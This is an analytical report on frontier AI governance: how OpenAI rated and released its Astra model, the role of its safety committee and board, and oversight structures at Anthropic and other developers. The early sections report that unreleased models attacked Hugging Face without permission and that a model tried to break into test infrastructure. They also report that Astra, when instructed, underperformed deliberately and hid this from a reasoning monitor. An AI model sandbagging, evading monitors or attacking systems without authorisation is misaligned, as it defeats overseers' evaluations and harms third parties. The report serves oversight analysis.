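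Tests by Irregular, an outside security laboratory, gave more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. OpenAI gave Astra the stricter Critical rating, although it could have used that finding to argue for High, since the definition of Critical refers to many hardened systems.

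#### The case for release

OpenAI had to address both a user who wanted to carry out a cyberattack and a model that started one without permission. For malicious users, it trained Astra to refuse more reliably, added monitoring, and initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. In tests designed to get around its refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests measured only the model's refusals, and an attacker would also have to get past the other safeguards. Even so, *Path to Astra* did not state the refusal rate the company had decided was necessary.

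OpenAI based a test on the July incident to see whether Astra would attack systems without permission. It gave models extremely difficult tasks and a tempting opportunity to break into the surrounding infrastructure instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to break in in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This result is encouraging, but the test resembles a failure OpenAI already knew about, so it is weaker evidence about kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen yet.

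According to the system card, an internal Safeguards Report informed the SAG's recommendation and leadership's decision to release Astra. OpenAI published a summary of the report but withheld details that could help attackers. The account shows that the SAG took part in the release decision, but not whether its members disagreed or asked for conditions that leadership rejected, or who ordered the slowdown in early August.

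On the day of release, OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers had told the model to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this from a monitor that read its reasoning. The monitor caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberately wrong answers, but had caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably if Astra tried it covertly.

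This matters for launch review because the Capabilities Report depends on test results. Deliberate underperformance could make a model's rating too low, though it could not explain a Critical rating. For example, OpenAI rated Astra below High for AI self-improvement partly because it scored 78% on debugging real research experiments, which was below the company's threshold. Astra hid its abilities in the monitoring test because researchers had told it to, so there is no particular reason to think that it also hid them in the debugging test. But reviewers will have more trouble ruling out deliberate underperformance as models become better at it.

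Outside evaluators could help only to a limited extent with that problem. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra had abilities that could let it evade monitoring, but did not test whether it could do so. The institute had little time and could not finish testing how well monitors would work when Astra acted as an agent.

### Did OpenAI write its rules too late?

When OpenAI updated the framework in April 2025, it had not yet specified which safeguards a model that reached Critical would need. It said it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached that threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the new text, pointed out the gap. OpenAI still had not specified the safeguards when Astra reached the threshold about 16 months later.

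Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation, argued that the company was improvising safeguards for Astra "at the moment of need". It credited OpenAI with pausing some work and recognising that the framework needed revision. But it thought that updating the framework in response to a serious incident, rather than before one, suggested it was not serving its purpose. The group also noted that OpenAI had promised to review the framework at least once a year.

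The charge of improvisation is partly overstated. An appendix to the April 2025 text listed isolated environments, restricted permissions, monitoring of a model's reasoning and access limited to trusted users as possible safeguards for High models. OpenAI used versions of all of these for Astra. But it had no Critical standard specifying how well they had to work. The company therefore had to set that standard while judging whether Astra's safeguards met it, in less than four weeks and with a product waiting for release.

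A provisional standard written before Astra existed would at least have made any later weakening visible. Some of the rules could reasonably have been written late, because engineers learn a great deal from a real model, and a detailed standard written in 2025 might have missed weaknesses that became obvious only in July 2026. That would justify revising the standard once Astra existed, but it is a poor reason for not having one.

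It is also debatable whether OpenAI halted development, as the framework required. It paused Astra work that did not meet the new security rules but continued smaller-scale training and evaluation. OpenAI might argue that it had announced the necessary controls on 7 August, so work that complied with them could continue, but on 18 August it was still putting the stronger requirements in place and had not published a general Critical standard. It might also argue that the duty to halt began only with the formal rating on 1 September. That is less persuasive because the framework calls for additional safeguards during development for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, as well as those that have.

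Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, reported in July that several experts believed the models behind the Hugging Face attack already met OpenAI's Critical definition. One of them, the founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, acknowledged that the wording was open to dispute. The definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used in the attack qualified. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the rating. It later called Astra the first model it had designated as Critical. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had deactivated the unreleased model that played a key role in the attack.

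An earlier dispute also concerned the framework's wording. In February 2026, critics said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a High cyber rating, without the required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that these safeguards applied only if the model could also act independently over long periods, and said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated that ability. The framework mentions this combination when it explains the risk, but its list of safeguards requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use of any High cyber model and does not repeat the condition. The critics' reading is more natural if the list is read alone, and OpenAI's depends on the accompanying explanation.

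The slowdown in August still counts in OpenAI's favour. The company held back its largest training run for weeks, delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and said its research suffered greatly. A policy with no practical force would not have led to this. It is harder to say how much of the delay was due to the framework, because any company whose models had just attacked another business would have been under pressure to stop and check. OpenAI also has not said when it originally planned to release Astra, so nobody outside the company can measure the delay.

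The framework gave staff a threshold that executives had accepted in advance, and OpenAI acted within a day of deciding that Astra might have reached it. The framework seems to have been much less helpful in deciding when it was safe to resume.

### Anthropic and the end of its pause commitment

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer share the decision to release a model. The officer carries out the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. Under the version in force in 2025, the officer also approved training and deployment decisions, reviewed major contracts and handled reports that the company had broken the policy. Anthropic's procedure requires a named executive to agree, whereas OpenAI's leadership can bypass its committee, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG).

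That does not make the officer independent. Jared Kaplan, who took the post in October 2024, is a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, so he was reviewing models he had a large part in creating. He would understand the evidence better than most outsiders, and other executives would find him hard to ignore, but he would also have strong reasons to want the models released.

Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to pause training or deployment if its safeguards did not keep up with a model's capabilities, whatever its competitors did. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, ended that unilateral commitment. It separated the measures Anthropic would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should adopt. Anthropic also committed to publishing a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some circumstances.

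Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be no safer. Kaplan told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The argument has some force, especially if the developer that stops also loses influence over regulation and the ability to study the most capable models. But every frontier company can make the same argument about the others, and if they all accept it, none will stop. Removing the commitment also makes it easier to defend a future decision to continue, because critics can no longer point to a broken promise.

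Two months later, in April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of the model's cyber capabilities. It said that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this. The case shows that a company can be cautious without a binding rule, but the caution depended on the judgement of the executives in charge, who could decide differently next time.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

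The other developers' published procedures differ mainly in how clearly they identify who decides. Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a critical capability level needs a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptably low. A corporate governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release. The company also extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployment for some capabilities. Its internal council has a more definite part in the decision than OpenAI's SAG does, but the council's members still work for the company.

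Under Microsoft's 2025 framework, the executives responsible for its AI governance programme, or their delegates, make the final decision after receiving the test results and a recommendation. This separates approval from the product team more clearly than if the head of the product decided. However, because the executives can delegate the decision, it is important to know who signs.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 assigned risk review to senior decision-makers, drawing on internal and external researchers. Meta would not release a model rated High until it had reduced the risk, and it would stop developing a model rated Critical. The commitment resembled OpenAI's, but "senior decision-makers" could mean almost anyone near the top of the company.

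xAI relied more on numerical limits. In its August 2025 framework, it aimed for its models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests and to lie less than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. It also planned to assign an owner to each major risk. Numbers make it easier to tell whether a model has passed, and they would have answered one of the complaints about Astra. But a model that lied in 49% of the test's cases would have met the honesty target, so a precise limit can still be a very weak one.

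## OpenAI's board and its safety committee

OpenAI's board can reverse a release decision and dismiss the executives who made it. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. He returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) six months later.

### The 2023 board crisis

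In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business. The nonprofit's directors owed their duty to its mission, and no investor could vote them out. Few company boards have had as much formal freedom to put safety first. But the directors relied on Altman and his staff to tell them what the company was doing, and former directors have since testified that they often weren't told.

Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, testified in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. According to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026), she gave this as her example of a wider pattern of secrecy, dishonesty and resistance to oversight. Khaleej Times reported that Shivon Zilis, another director at the time of the launch, testified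 that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication. Zilis's testimony should be treated with more caution than Toner's because she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, but the two accounts agree.

OpenAI's failure to tell its board about the ChatGPT launch beforehand looks worse now than it would have in November 2022. The company presented ChatGPT as a research preview, and it ran on a type of model OpenAI already sold to developers. Executives may have thought the launch too minor for the board, but without advance notice the directors could not judge that for themselves.

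Toner had given further reasons for the dismissal in a 2024 podcast interview. She said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes and had not disclosed that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. Ilya Sutskever, who was chief scientist and a director at the time of the dismissal, testified that he had spent about a year collecting evidence for the board that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Jurors also watched a recording in which a former director who had voted for the removal described a "toxic culture of lying", according to Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*.

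Altman testified that the dismissal had felt like "an incredible betrayal", California Insider reported. A review by the law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, also complicates the directors' account. It found that a breakdown of trust led to the dismissal, not concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. A breakdown of trust still matters for safety oversight, because directors who do not believe what the chief executive tells them will struggle to judge whether any product is safe.

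The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last. It said publicly only that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, and gave no examples. Employees who had never seen Sutskever's evidence had little reason to accept this. Mira Murati, whom the directors had appointed interim chief executive, pressed them for a fuller justification and later testified that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

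Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that after the dismissal he offered to create an AI project for Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and any employees who left with them. He wanted to prevent OpenAI's collapse, which would also have put Microsoft's large investment at risk. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to take up the offer unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

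If the directors had held firm, they might have kept control of a nonprofit with hardly any staff while the same people built the same models at Microsoft, so even a director who cared only about safety had a reason to give in. Dismissing the chief executive was also a drastic response to a problem that had been growing for at least a year. If the board had routinely reviewed releases, it could have acted on its doubts earlier and with much less disruption, by demanding evidence about one product or holding it back.

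### How the committee gained its powers

The first version of the SSC had little independence. OpenAI (2024) announced it in May, days after the leaders of the Superalignment team had left. Altman, the chief executive, was one of the four board directors on the committee. Five of the company's technical leaders also sat on it, including the heads of preparedness, safety systems and security. Its first task was to spend 90 days evaluating OpenAI's safety processes and then make recommendations to the full board. The technical leaders knew those processes well, but they and Altman were helping to evaluate work they were responsible for.

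In September 2024 OpenAI turned the SSC into an independent board committee. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair, and Altman left the committee. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leaders would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. Together with the full board, it could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. It would also receive reports on models after their release and meet regularly with the safety and security teams.

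| Date | Members | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, with five OpenAI technical leaders | Make recommendations to the board |
| September 2024 | Zico Kolter (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman | Delay a release, along with the full board |
| October 2025 | Four directors, still led by Kolter | Require safeguards or halt a release, under agreements with two states |
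| September 2026 | Paul Christiano joins | Unchanged |

The other members were Nakasone, a retired general who led US Cyber Command; Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. Of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, only D'Angelo kept his seat. The committee's powers rested on an unpublished resolution that the board passed in September 2024 and could presumably have changed at any time.

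### The agreements with California and Delaware

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit with its headquarters in California, so the attorneys general of both states could object to the plan. After a year of review and negotiation, they agreed in October 2025 not to object to a revised version. The business became a public benefit corporation (PBC), and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors.

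The agreement published by the California Department of Justice (2025) requires the PBC's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they deal with safety and security. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Suppose the voice feature from the earlier example needs another month of safety work, and the delay would cost $50 million. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh that cost against the danger to teenagers, but the agreement bars OpenAI's directors from doing so.

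The rule is strict, but a director can still frame a commercial argument as one about the mission. OpenAI's Charter lists technical leadership among its principles for pursuing the mission, so a director could argue that a month's delay would harm the mission by helping a less careful rival. The director might be right, and Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its commitment to pause. An outsider reading the minutes could not easily tell whether the director was worried about humanity or about market share.

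The SSC stayed with the nonprofit. It can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models", even when a model passes OpenAI's own thresholds for catastrophic risk. In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Kolter said the committee's concerns ranged from bioweapons and cyberattacks to the effects of chatbots on people's mental health. That remit is much wider than the Preparedness Framework's, and wide enough to include a product like ChatGPT's adult mode.

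The committee's chair must sit on the nonprofit's board but not on the PBC's. He may attend every meeting of the PBC's board and committees, and receives all the information regularly shared with the PBC's directors. Both states also wanted a second director who served only the nonprofit, and gave OpenAI a year to arrange it.

Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. Their main effect was to make those powers harder to remove. OpenAI must warn California's attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) called the SSC a "critical decision maker". In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Attorney General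 Rob Bonta said his office had secured concessions that would ensure "safety will be prioritized".

Not For Private Gain had campaigned against the restructuring. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result a substantial improvement on the original proposal but regretted that the mission-only rule did not clearly cover other decisions, such as lobbying. The group also feared that the committee could be biased towards speed, because the nonprofit would receive extra shares if the PBC's share price rose at least tenfold within 15 years. Committee members would not receive those shares themselves, so the incentive is weaker than a personal bonus, but it still gives the nonprofit a financial reason to want rapid growth.

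### Can the committee stop a release?

In November 2025 Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether the SSC had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential. Six months later he testified under oath at the Musk trial that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions it had asked for information or more data before its final review, and that this had also delayed a model. He also said that nobody had pushed back.

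His testimony is the best evidence that the committee does more than receive briefings. It also weakens an objection that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported at the time of the restructuring. Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Two formal delays are such evidence, although the public learned of them only because Musk had sued.

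As Not For Private Gain noted in a September 2026 review of the agreements, little is known about when or why the committee used these powers. Waiting a week for a missing test result is very different from blocking a product that executives badly want to launch. The absence of pushback could mean that executives accept the committee's authority, or that it has asked only for things they could easily give. Kolter spoke of requesting delays, whereas the agreement lets the committee require them, a difference that will matter only if an executive refuses a request.

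The committee's requests for data may be its more useful tool. A director can insist on seeing the results for teenagers first without accusing anyone of recklessness, and the company can't easily object to producing evidence it should already have. The 2023 board apparently had no comparable routine.

It is less clear whether the SSC can stop work on a model before release. Under the California agreement, the PBC and the nonprofit will sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. Read broadly, that right could cover a training run or a dangerous evaluation. But OpenAI had to give the contract only to the attorney general, and the public doesn't know how the contract defines safety and security. Not For Private Gain asked, for example, whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

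OpenAI has not updated its Preparedness Framework to reflect the agreements either. Not For Private Gain observed that the framework, which predates the restructuring, does not mention the SSC's power to require safeguards. An employee relying on the framework might not realise that the SSC could stop a model that had passed every threshold.

### Two boards with mostly the same directors

In early September 2026 the Foundation's board had ten directors, and all of them except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. Bret Taylor chaired both. The nonprofit's main power over the business is to appoint and remove the PBC's directors, so nine of the Foundation's directors were responsible for supervising a board they also sat on.

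The agreements deal with this partly through the mission-only rule, under which a director in principle owes the same duty on safety matters whichever board is meeting. Directors who serve on both boards must also take annual training in their duties from the PBC's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. But a director who has just reviewed revenue forecasts may find it hard to set them aside when considering a safety matter. Someone also has to decide which issues count as safety matters.

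Many directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten with commercial links to the company or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and the two directors who joined in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, lead financial companies that are customers. Only one of the six, D'Angelo, was among the committee's four members in 2024. His company, Quora, runs Poe, an app that is a major OpenAI customer. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the agreements, added that he held shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract about two months after the restructuring. These ties give him interests that a safety overseer would be better without, especially when a delay could reduce demand for chips, though they don't show that he has put those interests ahead of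 safety.

The PBC's other shareholders can also remove its directors with a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. After the restructuring, the Foundation held 26% of the shares. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation opposes a removal, about nine in ten of the remaining shares would have to support it. Removal would become easier if new investors diluted the Foundation's stake. Such a vote could not remove Kolter, because he does not sit on the PBC's board. His position depends on the Foundation's board, where directors who also serve the PBC hold most of the seats. The California agreement requires notice of changes to the safety committee's authority, but it does not mention replacing its chair or members.

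#### Paul Christiano's appointment

On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the SSC. Because he would attend the PBC's board only as a non-voting observer, his appointment gave the nonprofit its second independent director, about six weeks before the deadline. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later advised the US government on testing frontier models. He is keeping his government post but in that role will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

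Christiano is unusually outspoken for a director. On the day of his appointment, he estimated in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI was 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He called these figures subjective beliefs, not the output of a precise model. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that developers should slow down where necessary. He said that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour they could verify.

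*OpenAI Report Card* dismissed Christiano's appointment as the bare minimum and suggested it was a public relations move, since it came soon after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. The timing looks convenient, but a company that wanted only a reassuring name could have found someone less worried about its industry and less knowledgeable about how its models work. Christiano can tell which experiments are missing from an evaluation report. He and Kolter give the committee two members who specialise in machine learning.

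His appointment gives directors who serve only the nonprofit more weight on the committee than on the board. They now hold only two of the Foundation's eleven board seats. If the SSC's membership has otherwise stayed the same since 2024, they hold two of its five seats and still need one more vote for a majority.

The two states' terms also differed slightly. Delaware required at least two nonprofit directors who did not serve on the PBC's board, and Christiano's arrival clearly met that requirement. California's agreement said that at least one "current" nonprofit director, besides the chair, would serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" meant someone who was already a director in October 2025, one of them should have left the PBC's board. That would have reduced the number of people on both boards, whereas appointing Christiano only reduced their share of the nonprofit's board.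 "Current" could also mean anyone serving on the board at the deadline, and *OpenAI Report Card*, though hostile to the company, accepted that Christiano met California's requirement.

In *Public Good or Private Gain?* (November 2026), the law professor Maroussia Lévesque made a broader case against relying on such arrangements. She compared Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and argued that, despite their different legal structures, all three settle conflicts between mission and money in favour of money. She attributed this largely to the enormous cost of training and running AI systems. The events of 2023 fit her argument well, because a board with no duty to investors gave way to Microsoft's offer and the threatened loss of nearly all the staff. The SSC's two delays and OpenAI's slowdown of its Astra model in August 2026 fit it less well. However, a short delay may cost too little to test the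 argument properly, and OpenAI had just suffered a very public failure when it slowed down.

### Part-time members and no publicly known staff

The SSC's members are part-time directors with other jobs. They have to assess models that thousands of people build and test, and OpenAI now releases models more often than when it created the committee. In November 2025 Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, a sharp critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter, particularly if the committee could hire staff.

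Ten months later Calvin and four others signed Not For Private Gain's review, which found no public evidence that the nonprofit had anyone dedicated to overseeing the PBC. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly for grantmaking and general operations, and in September it still had no chief executive. OpenAI said in March that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in areas such as curing diseases, the effects of AI on jobs, and resilience to AI's risks. A small part of that sum could pay for a substantial oversight staff.

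Taylor described the nonprofit's role differently when he testified in May. Asked whether it had staff working on AI safety research, he said that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. It makes sense for the people closest to a model to make it safe, and a second research department inside the charity would duplicate their work. But overseers still need a few people who can read the full research results, talk to the staff who produced them, and tell the directors which questions to ask.

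The committee may already get some of this help. OpenAI promised in 2024 that the committee would meet regularly with the company's safety and security teams. But those employees depend on the PBC for pay and promotion, so they may hesitate to give a director a reason to delay their manager's launch. OpenAI has since allowed outside evaluators to work inside the company, which could give the committee a more independent source of information, provided their findings reach it directly.

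The California agreement gives the nonprofit a strong claim to more resources. The PBC must provide, free of charge, whatever staff, services and access to technology the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what it needs, the nonprofit's board decides. *OpenAI Report Card* overstates the agreement when it says it requires the Foundation to staff the SSC properly, because the text never mentions staff for the committee. But if Kolter wanted ten analysts, the Foundation's board could insist that the PBC provide them. Nine of the Foundation's directors also sit on the PBC's board. The public doesn't know whether the committee has ever asked for staff.

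### What the committee knew before July 2026

Some OpenAI employees had noticed warning signs as early as May, two months before the company disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain wrote that it was not publicly known whether the SSC had heard about those signs or about earlier failures to contain the models. OpenAI said the SSC would oversee its investigation. *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that by 10 September Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents and OpenAI had not answered questions about his position.

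If nobody told the committee, OpenAI had repeated its failure of 2022, when the board learned of ChatGPT from social media, but with a much more dangerous event. If the committee knew and let the tests continue, it either judged badly or lacked the expertise to see what the signs meant. It might also have received a brief, reassuring summary that its writers believed was accurate, since the employees who saw the early signs did not understand their significance. In that case, more authority would not have helped the committee, but an analyst working for it might have asked for the underlying logs.

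The SSC's formal channels were poorly suited to catching this kind of problem. OpenAI had promised briefings on the safety evaluations for major releases and reports on models after release, but the July incident involved models in training and testing. Kolter's right to information had a similar weakness. He receives what the PBC's directors regularly receive, along with any further safety information the company shares with them. The agreement would have prevented executives from informing the directors without informing him, but if they tell the directors nothing about a strange event in a test environment, he has no clear right to hear of it.

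A direct route for staff to report concerns to the committee could help it learn of safety problems sooner. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the SSC and other oversight bodies. They warned in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals were making their former colleagues afraid to speak. If they are right, the committee will find it harder to learn of the next problem early, however much information it is entitled to receive.

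### The agreements after a year

Not For Private Gain's September 2026 review covered 20 of OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general. The group still regarded the restructuring as a major loss for the public, so its favourable findings are more credible than they would be from an ally of the company, and its criticisms need more checking.

| Finding | Number of commitments |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 |
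| Presumed compliant | 8 |
| Partially compliant | 1 |
| Uncertain or not yet due | 3 |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 |

The five clear passes included the SSC's power to halt releases, based on Kolter's testimony. The three possible breaches concerned the mission-only rule, resources for the nonprofit and the independence of the PBC's directors. The reviewers did not claim to have proved a violation in any of these cases. On the mission-only rule, for example, they argued that the year's security incidents called OpenAI's priorities into question, but incompetence can cause a serious incident even when no one has put profit first. The largest category, "presumed compliant", mostly means that the reviewers had seen no sign of a breach, and outsiders would find it hard to detect a breach of several of those commitments.

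OpenAI's account is more favourable. When the Foundation announced Christiano's appointment, it said that the attorneys general had helped strengthen its governance, and that the SSC oversees safety and security across all of OpenAI. It also said its governance was stronger with people prepared to "challenge prevailing assumptions". Christiano wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously the other committee members, the rest of the board and the company's leaders were taking the risks.

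A public report could settle some of these questions. The PBC promised to report publicly on progress towards its mission at least once a year, and Not For Private Gain expected the first report soon after the restructuring's anniversary in late October 2026. OpenAI does not appear to have published it by early December. The agreement sets no exact date, so a short delay is not necessarily a breach. The group wants OpenAI to disclose in the report when the committee has delayed models, what resources it has and how it learned of the year's incidents, but the agreement doesn't require OpenAI to include any of this.

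Musk's lawsuit could have changed the structure far more than the attorneys general did. He accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and asked for up to $134 billion and the removal of Altman and Brockman (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Altman replied in court that OpenAI had built "this extremely large charity" through hard work (Fortune, 2026). The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026). The verdict was advisory, but the judge had said beforehand that she would very likely follow it.

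Sworn testimony was the trial's main contribution to the question of whether the SSC oversees safety well, which the jury was not deciding. Without that testimony, the public might still not know that the committee had ever delayed a model. California's attorney general can ask a court to enforce the October 2025 agreement, and his office said in September 2026 that it was investigating the attack on Hugging Face. The office can request the records that would show what the committee knew.

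## Trusts and controlling shareholders at other developers

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a published power to halt a release, and no other frontier developer is known to have a board committee with that power. At other developers, anyone who wants to overrule management must do so through the board of directors, so oversight depends heavily on who can choose and dismiss the directors. A trust chooses most of Anthropic's directors. The founders of Alphabet and Meta have enough votes to choose all of their companies' directors, Elon Musk controls the company that owns xAI, and Microsoft's directors answer to ordinary shareholders.

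### Anthropic's trust and its five classes of stock

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains why the company thought being a public benefit corporation was not enough. That legal form permits directors to consider the public but makes them accountable only to stockholders. Anthropic therefore created a trust whose trustees own no Anthropic stock and elect part of the company's board. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust was to choose one of five directors at first and three later, as time passed or the company raised more money. It now has the right to choose four of seven.

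Anthropic's founders gained their own special vote when the company went public in November 2026. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* had reported in August that the aim was to help insulate them from pressure by outside shareholders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, sets out five classes of stock, of which only Classes A and N carry a financial stake in the company.

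| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General shareholder matters, with at most 49.9% of the vote |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| F (a single share) | A company owned by seven co-founders | General shareholder matters, with 50.1% of the vote, including the directors the trust does not choose |
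| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |

The founders' voting power is far larger than their financial stake. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reported that each of the seven founders owns about 240 million Class A shares, and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company. The founders therefore own roughly 10% together. Each has pledged to give away 80% of that stake, which would leave them with about 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the vote.

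If most of the seven founders cannot agree, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares, so other investors would decide. The founders lose the special vote once their holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days, so at least five would have to leave. An eighth co-founder, Ben Mann, is not in the group (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

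### The trustees and the board

The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed to go public. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

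All four of Anthropic's trustees have run or advised large institutions, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that the trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trust had more safety expertise until 2024, when Paul Christiano, one of the original trustees, left. He is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Trustees without a technical background can recognise an evasive answer from an executive, but they will find it harder to notice that an evaluation has left out the most important experiment.

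Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported that the vacancy arose when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left the trust in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Barring trustees from owning stock does little to protect their independence if they can move straight into a senior post at the company, although there is no sign that the prospect of a job influenced Cuéllar's work as a trustee. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped select the first trustees, which may have preserved the mission or made the trust less independent of the founders.

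Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. In October 2026, KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* listed its members as Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Because the trust controls most of the board seats, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the usual requirement for an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. She is the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

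Stokel-Walker found that the filing did not make clear who has the final say over releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Frazier had seen no explicit requirement that executives defer to the board on this. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer ordinarily make the decision, and the board can presumably overrule them because it supervises management. But no public rule guarantees that the board will hear about a disputed release in time.

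### Who could replace the chief executive?

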